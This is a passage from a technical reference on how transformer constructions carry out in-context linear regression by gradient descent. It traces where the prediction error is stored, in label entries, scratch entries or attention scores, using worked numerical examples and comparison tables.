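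That average is not linear in $f$. With two categories whose embeddings are 1 and −1, it equals $\tanh f$. As $f$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the error on an example of the first category falls from 1 to about 0.24 to about 0.04, whereas $1 - f$ would go from 1 to 0 to −1. Subtracting the change in $f$ from the label entry would therefore give the wrong error. That simple update relies on regression with squared loss. Wang and colleagues instead get exact gradient steps by following each self-attention layer with a cross-attention layer, which draws on a separate set of vectors.

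### What is left for training to do

Two design choices produce the subtraction. The prompt format puts each label in the same coordinate where the layers build up the negative of the prediction. The residual stream only adds to that coordinate, so the label stays in the sum. Every token goes through the same matrices, so a layer that writes $-f(x_q)$ at the query token also writes $-f(x_i)$ at the examples.

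Finding the error in the label entry of such a network is therefore weak evidence about what the network has learned. The algebra puts the error there even before training, so a probe would find it then too, as long as the attention scores ignored the label entry.

Training has to make the later layers use the label entry, with the right sign and a sensible step size. It could instead set the value matrix of every layer after the first to zero, which would leave the errors in the stream without any effect, as in a one-layer network. But the original labels are no longer stored separately after the first layer, so any later layer that uses the label entry gets the errors, even if the labels would be better for the task.

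This doesn't make the errors less real. In the example, the second layer adds 1.35 to the prediction because the entries are 0.1 and 2.2, and it would add something else if they were different. What the network did not have to learn is where to put them. (Their presence doesn't follow from the output either, since a network with a folded error could give the same one.)

### Starting from another guess

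With a nonzero $W_0$, the label entry differs from the error after one layer, and the same is true at every depth. The layers add only the changes to the model, so an example's label entry is

$$\ell_j^{(k)} = y_j - (W_k - W_0)\,x_j ,$$

which is the error plus $W_0 x_j$. The value matrix corrects for this. It computes $W_0 x_j - \ell_j^{(k)}$, which equals $W_k x_j - y_j$, the error with its sign reversed.

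With $W_0 = 1$ in the two-pair example, the initial errors are 0 and 2, and the first layer brings $W$ to 1.4. The errors are then −0.4 and 1.2, while the label entries are 0.6 and 3.2. In the second layer, the value vectors contain $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and $2 - 3.2 = -1.2$, which are the exact errors with their signs reversed. A researcher who looked only at the stream between the layers would find the label entries but not the errors.

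A designer can avoid this by having an earlier layer subtract $W_0 x_j$ from every label before the gradient steps begin. The zero-start matrices can then perform those steps, and the label entry contains the error from the beginning. So a detail that doesn't affect the predictions can determine whether the error is in the label entry or only in the value vector.

### When the inputs change too

So far the inputs have stayed the same from layer to layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with several linear layers do better than plain gradient descent, and they describe the method as a variant that they call GD++. A GD++ layer changes the label entries as before and, at the same time, transforms the inputs:

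$$x_j^{(k+1)} = H_k\,x_j^{(k)}, \qquad H_k = I - \gamma_k\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{(k)} x_i^{(k)\top}.$$

A single attention head can do both. Its value vectors contain the inputs as well as the label entries, and its output matrix multiplies the inputs by $-\gamma_k$.

The transformation makes later gradient steps more effective. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a step size that is safe for the first direction is too small for the second. If the sum of squared inputs along some direction is $\lambda$, GD++ changes it to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, sums of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, which reduces their ratio from 5 to about 1.5.

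It is not obvious that the label entries still contain errors, since the network no longer has the original inputs. But the matrix $H_k$ is the same for every token, including the query. After $k$ layers, each input is therefore $M_k x_j$, where $M_k = H_{k-1}\cdots H_0$ and $x_j$ is the original input. The label entries change by

$$\ell_j^{(k+1)} = \ell_j^{(k)} - \Big[\frac{\eta_k}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{(k)}\,x_i^\top M_k^\top M_k\Big] x_j .$$

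The bracket is also the same for every token. If we define it as the change from $W_k$ to $W_{k+1}$, the earlier induction still gives $\ell_j^{(k)} = y_j - W_k x_j$. The bracket also shows that, on the original regression problem, GD++ performs gradient descent with the preconditioner $M_k^\top M_k$, which depends on the inputs in the prompt, unlike the fixed matrices $A_k$ of Lemma 1. Ahn and colleagues consider a more general version, with a full matrix in place of $\gamma_k$ and another in the scores. The same argument covers it, because each input is still multiplied by a matrix that all tokens share.

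In the two-pair example with $\gamma = 0.1$, the first layer halves the inputs to 0.5 and 1, and the query input to 1.5. The label entries are 0.1 and 2.2, the same as without the transformation. If $\eta/N$ stays at 0.1, the second layer changes $W$ to 1.0125 and the entries to −0.0125 and 1.975. The entry for example 2 equals $4 - 1.0125 \cdot 2$, which uses the original input. The transformed input would give 2.9875, so a researcher looking for these errors in a GD++ network has to calculate them from the original inputs.

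GD++ does not work well with a nonzero $W_0$. The value matrix would have to supply $W_0 x_j$, but after the first layer it can only compute $W_0 M_k x_j$. No fixed matrix can correct for this in general because $M_k$ differs between prompts, so the value vectors no longer contain the errors of the model that makes the prediction.

### The query token has no error

The query's label entry, $-W_k x_q$, is the network's prediction subtracted from zero, which is a placeholder for the missing label. Without the true label, the network can't compute the query's error. If it could, it could add that error to the prediction and get the exact answer.

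Ahn and colleagues show that starting the query's label entry at the true label instead of zero would increase its final value by exactly $y_q$ and change nothing else in the network. In the two-pair example with a true label of 6, the final entry would be 1.95 instead of −4.05. They use this in a proof to rewrite the training loss as the average square of that entry. During an ordinary run the entry starts at zero, so 1.95 never appears in the network. The training procedure calculates it outside the network to adjust the projection matrices. The errors inside the network are those on the examples, and they adjust $W$.

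The placeholder can also cause errors if tokens can attend to the query token. This makes no difference in a single zero-start layer, but Ding and colleagues note that it contaminates the prediction of a deeper network. By the second layer, the query's label entry is no longer zero, and the layer treats it as the error of an example with the label 0. In the two-pair example, the query contributes $-2.7 \cdot 3 = -8.1$ to the second gradient step, which outweighs the two real examples together. $W$ falls from 0.9 to 0.54 and the prediction from 2.7 to 1.62. With more layers, the network would fit a line to three points, including the false pair $(3, 0)$.

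In this case, the label entries of the examples still hold exact errors, 0.46 and 2.92 for $W = 0.54$, but they are the errors of a model that the network has fitted to the wrong data.

### When examples can only draw on earlier ones

In the networks described so far, every example attends to all the others. Ding and colleagues call this a prefix language model. Many language models are instead causal, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. An example early in the prompt and a query with the same input then get different updates, because the query can attend to more examples.

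The label entry still contains an error, but each position has its own model. Ding and colleagues prove that, with the same matrices and a causal mask, the entry of example $j$ is $y_j - w_j^{(k)} x_j$, where

$$w_j^{(k+1)} = w_j^{(k)} + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\big(y_i - w_i^{(k)} x_i\big)\,x_i^\top .$$

Each term of the sum uses the error of a different model. The query's prediction comes from $w_N$, the model at the last example, provided the query doesn't attend to itself.

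The table below compares the three arrangements for the two-pair example. The last column gives the prediction each would approach as layers are added.

| Which tokens are available | Entry of example 1 after 2 layers | Entry of example 2 | Prediction after 2 layers | Eventual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, not the query | −0.35 | 1.3 | 4.05 | 5.4 |
| All examples and the query | 0.46 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
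| Only the same and earlier examples | 0.81 | 1.14 | 4.29 | 6 |

In the causal network, the model that answers the query has $w = 1.43$ after two layers. Its error on example 1 is −0.43, but example 1's label entry is 0.81, because the model at that position has only reached $w = 0.19$. If "the prediction error" means the error of the model that answers the query, only the last example's label entry is guaranteed to contain it.

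The difference grows with depth. In a causal network with a small enough step size, every model $w_j$ eventually fits its own example exactly, so all the label entries go to zero, even if no single linear model could fit every example. In the two-pair example, the model at the first position approaches 1 and the model at the second approaches 2. Both label entries approach zero, yet the model used for the prediction is wrong by 1 on the first example.

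Ding and colleagues show that these final models are related by online gradient descent, which processes the examples one at a time. Each model changes the one before it just enough to fit the next example:

$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{(y_{j+1} - w_j x_{j+1})\,x_{j+1}^\top}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}.$$

For the second example, the bracket is $4 - 1 \cdot 2 = 2$, and the model changes from 1 to $1 + 2 \cdot 2/4 = 2$. The bracket is a prediction error in the formula for the final models, but the final label entry of that example is 0. So a causal network can produce the result of one error-correcting method while its label entries contain the errors of another.

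Ding and colleagues measured how much this worsens predictions, using linear networks with these matrices, given 40 noise-free examples with 16 input coordinates. With or without the causal mask, the squared error on the examples fell at a steady exponential rate from layer to layer. The squared error on the queries also fell this way without the causal mask, but it stayed above 0.1 with the mask. Even in the limit of infinitely many layers, the causal network needed more than 100 examples to bring the squared error on queries below 0.01, and more still when the inputs were not centred on zero.

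They found a similar gap in trained 24-layer transformers with softmax attention. The squared error on linear regression was 0.0025 without the causal mask and 0.016 with it. When all the layers shared the same weights, the errors were 0.0086 and 0.19. These figures measure only prediction error, so they don't show that the trained networks kept errors in their label entries. But they are consistent with the calculation for the hand-built networks, in which the examples' entries can shrink to almost nothing while the answer to the query stays wrong.

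## Constructions that put the error in a scratch entry or an attention score

In the label-entry networks, the layers update the labels, and no activation holds the linear model. A designer can instead store the model in its own entries and update it at every step, leaving the labels unchanged. The network then has to recompute the errors at each step, and the designer has to choose where to store them.

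*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) puts the error in a scratch entry, while *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts it in the attention scores. In both constructions the labels are single numbers, so the model is a vector $w$ and its prediction is $w \cdot x$.

### Layers as instructions

Akyürek and colleagues use ordinary transformer layers, with softmax attention and a feed-forward part, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Each example takes two tokens. The first holds the input $x_i$, with a zero in its label entry, and the second holds the label $y_i$, with zeros in its input entries. The remaining entries of every token are scratch space.

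The proof treats each layer as one instruction that reads some entries and writes to others. There are four instructions:

- `mov` copies entries from one token to a later one.
- `mul` multiplies two groups of entries in the same token, treating each group as a matrix or vector.
- `div` divides a group of entries by the absolute value of another entry.
- `aff` applies a fixed matrix to each of two groups of entries and adds the results, plus a fixed vector.

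Their Lemma 1 states that a single layer can carry out any of these. The attention part fetches the entries, using position codes with very large values so that the softmax puts almost all its weight on the chosen token. The feed-forward part then does the arithmetic.

Multiplication takes a trick, because a feed-forward layer only applies fixed matrices and a fixed nonlinear function. The construction uses the curvature of that function, here the GeLU, near zero:

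$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GeLU}(x) - \mathrm{GeLU}(y)\big].$$

The formula is accurate only for small numbers, so the layer shrinks its inputs and then scales the result back up. For $1 \times (-0.1)$, the formula gives about −0.076 if we apply it directly and −0.0997 if we first divide both numbers by ten. The construction can therefore approximate gradient descent as closely as the designer likes, but not exactly.

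Gradient descent doesn't need the `div` operation. Akyürek and colleagues use `div` in a second construction, which computes a closed-form ridge regression update without subtracting a prediction from a label.

### One gradient step, entry by entry

Theorem 1 is about a gradient step on a single example:

$$w' = w - 2\alpha\,\big[x_1(w \cdot x_1 - y_1) + \lambda w\big].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The proof in the appendix consists of nine instructions, and so nine layers:

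1. `mov` copies $x_1$ to the token that holds $y_1$.
2. `aff` computes $w \cdot x_1$, with $w$ as its fixed matrix.
3. `aff` subtracts the label, which gives $w \cdot x_1 - y_1$.
4. `mul` multiplies this by the input, which gives $x_1(w \cdot x_1 - y_1)$.
5. `aff` writes $w$ into entries of its own, as a fixed vector.
6. `aff` includes the $\lambda$ term.
7. `aff` takes the step and replaces $w$ with $w'$.
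8. `mov` copies $w'$ to the query token.
9. `mul` computes the prediction $w' \cdot x_q$.

We can follow this with the first pair from the earlier example, $x = 1$ with label 1, and the query input 3. We start from $w = 0.9$, set $\lambda$ to zero, and set $2\alpha = 0.1$ to match the earlier $\eta/N = 0.1$. Ignoring the small inaccuracy of `mul`, the three tokens contain these numbers:

| Entry | Token of $x_1$ | Token of $y_1$ | Query token |
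|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $w \cdot x$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| $w \cdot x$ minus label | 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| Input times the entry above | 0.9 | −0.1 | 8.1 |
| New $w$ after instruction 7 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| New $w$ after instruction 8 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Prediction with the new $w$ | 0.81 | 0.91 | 2.73 |

The prediction error on this example is 0.1. The token of $y_1$ stores −0.1, the error with its sign reversed, as an explicit scratch entry and also keeps the original label. The same instructions apply to the other two tokens with a zero in place of a label, so their entries in that row are predictions rather than errors. The instructions also produce wrong values for the new $w$ in these tokens, 0.81 and 0.09. These are harmless because instruction 8 copies only from the token of $y_1$ and overwrites the 0.09.

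The prediction no longer depends on the error entry after instruction 4. Adding 1 to the entry between instructions 3 and 4 would lower the new $w$ by 0.1 and the prediction by 0.3, from 2.73 to 2.43. Making the same change after instruction 4 would have no effect, even though the entry still holds −0.1. A probe would find the error equally well at both times.

### Where the model comes from, and what it costs

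In this first step, the starting $w$ is part of the layers' fixed matrices and biases, so the entry holds the error of a guess that is the same for every prompt, as in the one-layer construction with a nonzero $W_0$. Akyürek and colleagues point out that $w'$ is now in the hidden state, so the network can repeat the procedure with it. For the second example, a `mul` must replace the `aff` in instruction 2, because 0.91 depends on the prompt and a fixed matrix cannot contain it.

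For the second pair, $x = 2$ with label 4, the prediction is $0.91 \cdot 2 = 1.82$ and the error entry holds −2.18. The model moves to $0.91 + 0.1 \cdot 2.18 \cdot 2 = 1.346$. The label-entry network used an error of 2.2 and went from 0.9 to 1.35, because it computed both errors from the same model before taking a step. It runs gradient descent on all the examples together, while this network runs it on one example at a time.

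This construction needs many layers. A step takes nine layers and uses one example, so a pass through $n$ examples takes a number of layers proportional to $n$, whereas one layer of linear self-attention takes a step on all the examples at once. The width is more modest. With $d$ input coordinates, the quantities in the proof fill $4d + 3$ entries, plus the position codes and some working space. Later steps can reuse the scratch entries, which keeps the total width proportional to $n + d$ instead of $nd$ but erases the old errors.

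Akyürek and colleagues present these resource counts as upper bounds on what a transformer needs to implement the algorithm, not as a description of what training produces. They probed trained networks for the weight vector and for the sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels, but not for the error.

A network can hold the error in a scratch entry without a separate entry for the model. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses three layers of linear self-attention with four entries per token, and the network's output approximates two gradient steps when there are many examples. Before the third layer, one entry holds a weighted sum of the input and the label, each with its average subtracted. Up to scale, this sum is the label minus a multiple of the input, which is the form of a prediction error. The third layer multiplies this entry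 by the input, sums the products over the tokens, multiplies the total by each token's own input, and writes the result. Like the label-entry networks, it therefore writes a change in the prediction rather than a new slope.

### The error as an attention score

Every term in the gradient is an error times an input. In von Oswald and colleagues' layer, the error is in the value vector and the input enters through the score, $x_i \cdot x_j$. Bai and colleagues instead put the error in the score and the input in the value vector.

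Each token holds $x_i$, $y_i$, the current $w$, a constant 1, and a marker that is 1 for examples and 0 for the query. The entries for $w$ start at zero. A head's query matrix selects $w$ from the receiving token, and its key matrix selects $x_j$ and $y_j$ from example $j$. The dot product of the resulting query and key vectors is $a\,(w \cdot x_j) + b\,y_j + d$, where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fixed numbers set by the matrices.

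Instead of a softmax, the layer applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and then divides by the number of tokens. Bai and colleagues chose this for technical convenience. With several heads, numbered by $m$, the layer changes $w$ to

$$w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_m c_m\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_m\,(w \cdot x_j) + b_m\,y_j + d_m\big)\Big]\,x_j ,$$

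where the value matrices supply the factors $c_m$ and the step size. This is a gradient step if the square bracket equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Proposition C.2 proves that one attention layer can do this, exactly or approximately depending on the loss.

The score does not depend on the receiving token's input, so every token receives the same update and holds the same $w$. The labels and inputs do not change. The layer must also exclude the query token, which would otherwise count as an example with label 0. It uses the marker to subtract a large constant from the query token's dot product, and the ReLU maps the result to zero.

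### Two heads for one signed error

For half the squared error, the derivative is the prediction minus the label. Call these $s$ and $t$. A ReLU cannot output a negative number, but two heads together can supply both signs:

$$s - t = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - s).$$

The score in the first head is the amount by which the model overshoots the label, and the score in the second is the amount by which it undershoots. For the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$ with $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer starts from $w = 0$ and brings it to 0.9. Unlike the 0.9 in the previous construction, this one comes from the prompt. The next two layers then compute these scores:

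| Layer | $w$ before | Example | Overshoot score | Undershoot score | $w$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.575 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.575 |

In layer 2, the activation that equals 0.1 is the undershoot score of example 1. The values of $w$ are the same as in the label-entry network, so the predictions of the two networks are identical too. (Bai and colleagues require $|a| + |b| + |d| \le 1$ in each head, which makes $a$ and $b$ one half in size. The score is then 0.05 and $c$ is 2, which makes no difference to the result.)

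Neither score is an explicit error by itself. The error on example 1 changes sign between the two layers and moves from one head to the other, so a researcher who followed only the undershoot head would record 0.1 and then 0. The scores represent the signed error only as the difference between the two heads, and no activation holds that difference for a single example, because each head multiplies its scores by its own value vectors and sums the results over the examples before the layer combines the heads.

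In the overshoot head, the dot product before the ReLU is exactly $w \cdot x_j - y_j$, including its sign, for every example and every prompt. It meets the definition of an explicit error, although it exists only until the ReLU acts on it.

Without the ReLU, as in linear self-attention, the score would be this dot product and one head would be enough. With a softmax, the scores could not contain the error. A softmax would turn the dot products 0.1 and 2.2 into about 0.11 and 0.89, and the 0.11 would change whenever the error on the second example did, so the factor between score and error would differ from prompt to prompt. Putting the error in the score therefore requires an attention layer that current language models do not normally have, though Bai and colleagues cite experiments in which ReLU attention did as well as softmax attention on many language tasks.

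### Reading out the prediction

Theorem 13 uses $L + 1$ layers for $L$ gradient steps. The first $L$ layers are identical. The last one computes $w \cdot x_i$ at every token, again as the difference between two ReLU scores, and adds it to the label entry. The query token's label entry is zero before this addition, so afterward it holds the prediction.

At the example tokens, the last layer also adds the prediction $w \cdot x_i$ to the label $y_i$, which no earlier layer has changed, so the entry becomes $y_i + w \cdot x_i$. After two steps in the running example, the two entries are 2.35 and 6.7, while the errors are −0.35 and 1.3. The identity that puts the errors into the label entries of the other networks does not hold here, because it requires layers that write the prediction with a minus sign.

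The read-out also affects the result of a patching experiment. Each of the three tokens computes its own copy of the scores, and the last layer averages the $w$ of all three. Adding 1 to the undershoot score of example 1 at the query token alone, in the last layer before the read-out, would raise that token's $w$ by 0.1. The prediction would rise by only 0.1, because the averaging reduces the effect to a third. Changing all three copies would raise the prediction by 0.3, as a single change to the label entry did in the earlier network. A small effect from patching one copy would therefore not mean that the network makes little use of the error.

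The construction uses only one layer for each step, two heads for squared loss, and $2d + 3$ entries per token. Inputs and labels must be bounded so that the constant that excludes the query token can be large enough. The construction also assumes that each example's input and label share a token. Bai and colleagues show that two more layers can combine them if they start in separate tokens.

### Losses other than the squared error

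A label entry that changes by subtraction gives the right error only for squared loss. Bai and colleagues' layers have both $w$ and the original label, so they can compute the derivative of other losses at every step. For example, in logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the model converts $w \cdot x_j$ into a probability, and the error is that probability minus the label.

This error is a curved function of $w \cdot x_j$, so the layer has to approximate it with a sum of many ReLUs, one per head. In the paper's bound, the number of heads grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted inaccuracy. When the loss is convex, the approximation errors add up from step to step rather than multiply. Squared loss has no approximation error because its derivative is already a sum of two ReLUs.

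With many heads, the dot product before each ReLU is a weighted sum of the prediction, the label and a constant. The layer approximates the error only through the weighted sum over all the heads, so no single dot product equals the error. The same construction therefore has an explicit error for one loss and an error spread over many scores for another.

### Storing the model and storing the error

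Some later work deliberately keeps $w$ in its own entries. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) adopts this separation from Bai and colleagues, and requires the network to output $w$ itself instead of the label of a query. But a stored $w$ is not evidence of stored errors. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* shows that gated recurrent networks, which process the examples one after another, also learn to take one gradient step from zero. Since the query comes last, the network's state has to carry the equivalent of the model after that step. That model is a sum of labels times inputs, so computing it needs no subtraction.

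The table compares the constructions for squared loss. "Fixed start" means a nonzero $W_0$ in the value matrix.

| Construction | Where the error is | Does an activation hold the model? | How long the error lasts | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, zero start (von Oswald and colleagues) | Label entry, as the label itself | No | Until the layer updates the entry | The value matrix of the same layer |
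| One layer, fixed start (von Oswald and colleagues) | Value vector | No | Within the layer | The sum weighted by the attention scores |
| Several layers, zero start | Label entry, then value vector | No | Until the next layer updates the entry | The value matrix of the next layer |
| Several layers, fixed start | Value vector | No | Within each layer | The sum weighted by the attention scores |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Scratch entry in the label's token | Yes, in entries of its own | Until a later step reuses the entry | The next layer, which multiplies it by the input |
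| Bai and colleagues | Dot product before the ReLU; afterwards, the difference between two scores | Yes, in every token | Within each layer | The ReLU, whose output multiplies the value vector $x_j$ |

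## The same predictions without a separate error

The multi-layer networks described so far all compute the prediction errors somewhere, but gradient descent does not require this. We can multiply out its steps into a formula with no label-minus-prediction term, and a network can compute that formula instead.

### Multiplying out the steps

We take single-number labels again, so the model is a vector $w$. Two averages over the examples are enough to write the gradient step:

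$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i .$$

$S$ contains no labels, and $b$ contains no predictions. The gradient step becomes

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta\,(b - S w_k) = (I - \eta S)\,w_k + \eta\, b .$$

The last expression multiplies the model by a matrix and adds a vector, and both stay the same from step to step. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, the first step gives $\eta b$, the second gives $\eta b + (I - \eta S)\,\eta b$, and so on. After $K$ steps, the prediction for the query is

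$$\hat y_q = \eta\, b^\top \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta S)^k\, x_q .$$

This form replaces the repeated subtraction of predictions from labels with powers of a matrix that depends only on the inputs. The labels appear once, in $b$.

In the two-pair example, with inputs 1 and 2, labels 1 and 4, $\eta = 0.2$ and a query input of 3, the averages are $S = 2.5$ and $b = 4.5$, so $\eta b = 0.9$ and $1 - \eta S = 0.5$. The prediction is $0.9 \cdot 3 = 2.7$ after one step and $0.9 \cdot (1 + 0.5) \cdot 3 = 4.05$ after two, as before. The calculation does not involve the errors 0.1 and 2.2 that the label-entry network uses in its second layer.

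The formula leaves open what the matrix powers should multiply. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, and $y$ the list of labels, so that $b = X^\top y / N$. Then

$$X^\top\Big(I - \frac{\eta}{N} X X^\top\Big) = (I - \eta S)\,X^\top ,$$

so we can move the powers from one side of $X^\top$ to the other. If they multiply the labels, the result after $k$ steps is $(I - \frac{\eta}{N} X X^\top)^k\, y$, which is the list of prediction errors. The label-entry network computes exactly this list. If the powers multiply the query input instead, the intermediate results contain no labels.

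### A network that leaves the labels alone

The following linear-attention network applies the powers to the query input. It is this reference's own derivation and not a published construction.

Each token holds four groups of entries, $(x, u, y, o)$. The input $x$ and the label $y$ never change. The entries $u$ are a working copy of the input, so $u = x$ at the start, and $o$ collects the output, starting from 0. The query token has $y = 0$. Every layer has the same matrices:

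1. The keys read $x$ and the queries read $u$, so the attention score between example $i$ and token $j$ is $x_i \cdot u_j$.
2. The value vector of example $i$ holds $-x_i$ in the position of $u$ and $y_i$ in the position of $o$.
3. The output matrix multiplies by $\eta/N$.

As in the earlier networks, the sum includes only the examples. One layer therefore computes

$$u_j \leftarrow u_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,(x_i \cdot u_j) = (I - \eta S)\,u_j, \qquad o_j \leftarrow o_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot u_j) = o_j + \eta\, b \cdot u_j .$$

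After $k$ layers, $u_j = (I - \eta S)^k x_j$, and $o_j$ is the sum in the formula above. At the query token, the two-pair example gives these numbers:

| | Score with example 1 | Score with example 2 | $u$ afterwards | $o$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Layer 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 4.05 |

The second layer adds $0.1 \times (1 \cdot 1.5 + 4 \cdot 3) = 1.35$ to the prediction. The label-entry network adds the same total, but it multiplies the errors 0.1 and 2.2 by the original scores 3 and 6. The two examples therefore contribute 0.03 and 1.32 in the label-entry network, compared with 0.15 and 1.2 in this one.

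The error is folded at any depth and for any prompt, because no step in computing the query's prediction combines an example's label with a prediction for that example. The keys, queries and scores depend only on inputs, and each entry of a value vector holds either an input coordinate or a label. By the second layer, the labels are no longer the errors of the network's current model.

It would be wrong to conclude that the network corrects nothing. If $c_i$ is $\eta/N$ times the sum of all the scores that example $i$ has received from the query so far, then

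$$u = x_q - \sum_i c_i\, x_i, \qquad o = \sum_i c_i\, y_i .$$

In the example, $c_1 = 0.45$ and $c_2 = 0.9$ after two layers, so $u = 3 - 0.45 \cdot 1 - 0.9 \cdot 2 = 0.75$ and $o = 0.45 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 4 = 4.05$. The network approximates the query input as a weighted sum of the example inputs, then applies the same weights to the labels. The entries $u$ hold the part of the query input not yet accounted for, and each layer takes a gradient step that reduces it. So $u$ is an explicit error for a different regression problem, whose target is $x_q$. Changing the labels would not change $u$, so it cannot be the prediction error $y_i - w \cdot x_i$.

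### What the example tokens hold

The example tokens change too. After $k$ layers, the output entry of example $j$ is $o_j = w_k \cdot x_j$, the model's prediction for that example. The entries are 0.9 and 1.8 after the first layer, and 1.35 and 2.7 after the second. Subtracting them from the labels gives the exact prediction errors, which are 0.1 and 2.2 after the first layer, and −0.35 and 1.3 after the second.

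A linear probe could do this subtraction and would recover the errors perfectly. But the network doesn't do it, and no later computation reads $o$ at the example tokens, because the keys read $x$, the queries read $u$ and the value vectors contain only $x$ and $y$. Whether the error is still explicit is arguable and depends on the definition. If any direction in the residual stream counts as a place to store it, then the direction "$y$ minus $o$" holds an explicit error that nothing uses. If only the coordinates of the design count, the error is a quantity that a researcher can calculate from two activations.

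We can remove this by-product without changing the matrices. If $u$ starts at zero in the example tokens, their scores are zero, and neither $u$ nor $o$ changes there. The query token goes through the same computation as before. Each example token now holds only its own input and label, but its prediction error also depends on the other examples through $w$. The query token holds the prediction $w \cdot x_q$ but no individual labels. No token holds the error, so a probe on a single token's activations could not recover it exactly. A probe on the example tokens would give opposite results for two networks that compute the query's prediction in the same way.

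The network also doesn't need the additional entries if it updates only the query token. The examples then keep their original inputs and labels, so in the usual format, with the input above the label, the query's input entries can serve as $u$ and its label entry as $o$. This makes the error-free network no wider than the label-entry network.

### Two tests

The two networks compute the same function of the prompt, so we have to change something during a run to tell them apart.

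The first test adds 1 to the label entry of example 1 between the first and second layers. In the label-entry network, this raises the prediction by 0.3, as before. In the error-free network, the score has fallen from 3 to 1.5, so the prediction rises by only 0.15. Making the same change before the first layer would change the prompt itself, and both predictions would rise by 0.45.

The size of the difference depends on the step size $\eta$. A change after the first layer has its full effect in the label-entry network, but the error-free network reduces it by the factor $I - \eta S$, which is 0.5 here. If the factor were 0.99, the two networks would respond almost identically, and the test would need very accurate measurements to distinguish them.

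The second test bars the example tokens from updating. This makes no difference to the error-free network, which still predicts 4.05. In the label-entry network, the labels stay at 1 and 4, so the second layer adds 2.7 again and the prediction becomes 5.4. (By coincidence, this is also the least-squares answer in this example. A third layer would take the prediction to 8.1.)

An unchanged prediction in the second test is not enough to show that a network has no explicit error, however. In Bai and colleagues' network, where every token computes the errors for itself, barring the examples from updating would spoil the averaged read-out, but the query token's $w$ would still reach 1.35. The first test would give 0.3 for this network, because a change to a stored label changes the error by the same amount. The two tests together distinguish all three designs:

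| Network | Where the error is | Add 1 to label entry 1 after layer 1 | Bar the example tokens from updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-entry network | Label entry, then value vector | Prediction rises by 0.3 | Prediction becomes 5.4 |
| Error-free network | Nowhere that the prediction depends on | Prediction rises by 0.15 | Prediction stays at 4.05 |
| Bai and colleagues | Attention scores | Prediction rises by 0.3 | The query token's $w$ stays at 1.35, but the read-out fails |

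### A published network of the same kind

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, prove that a transformer can carry out a faster method while leaving the labels alone. The method is the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $X^\top X$ by the rule

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M (X^\top X) M .$$

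In their construction, the token for each example input holds $x_i$ and a transformed copy $M x_i$. Each Newton step improves the copy, while the labels stay unchanged in separate tokens. The network uses the labels only after the last step, when it multiplies them by the transformed inputs and sums the products to get $w$. For $k$ Newton steps, the network has $k + 8$ layers, including three to set up the first estimate and five to read out the prediction. It uses ReLU attention and feed-forward layers, so it is further from linear attention than the error-free network above.

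Newton's rule also corrects an error, since we can write it as $M + M(I - X^\top X M)$. The bracket measures how far $M$ is from the inverse of $X^\top X$, and it contains no labels. In the two-pair example, $X^\top X$ is 5 and the sum of the labels times the inputs is 9. Starting from $M = 0.1$, the estimates are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1875, which correspond to $w = 0.9$, 1.35 and 1.6875. Gradient descent reaches the last value after four steps. Fu and colleagues note that the powers of $X^\top X$ in the result grow exponentially with the number of Newton steps but only linearly with the number of gradient steps.

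Halfway through this network, it has not yet used the labels, so it has no predictions on the examples and no errors. It still solves the regression problem.

### Delta-rule layers

The label-entry network and the error-free network have different matrices, and editing the same entries affects the two networks differently. The question is harder when we can write the update of a single layer, with one set of matrices, either with or without the error. This is true of delta-rule layers, which some recent language models use in place of most of their softmax attention.

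These layers process the tokens in order. In plain linear attention, each token adds $v_t k_t^\top$ to the matrix that acts on the query vectors. This matrix is a linear model from keys to values, so we call it $W$. (Several of the papers call it $S$, which already stands for an average here.) Schlag and colleagues point out that a matrix of fixed size can store only a limited number of pairs without interference, and that a purely additive rule cannot replace old ones. They therefore use the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

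$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

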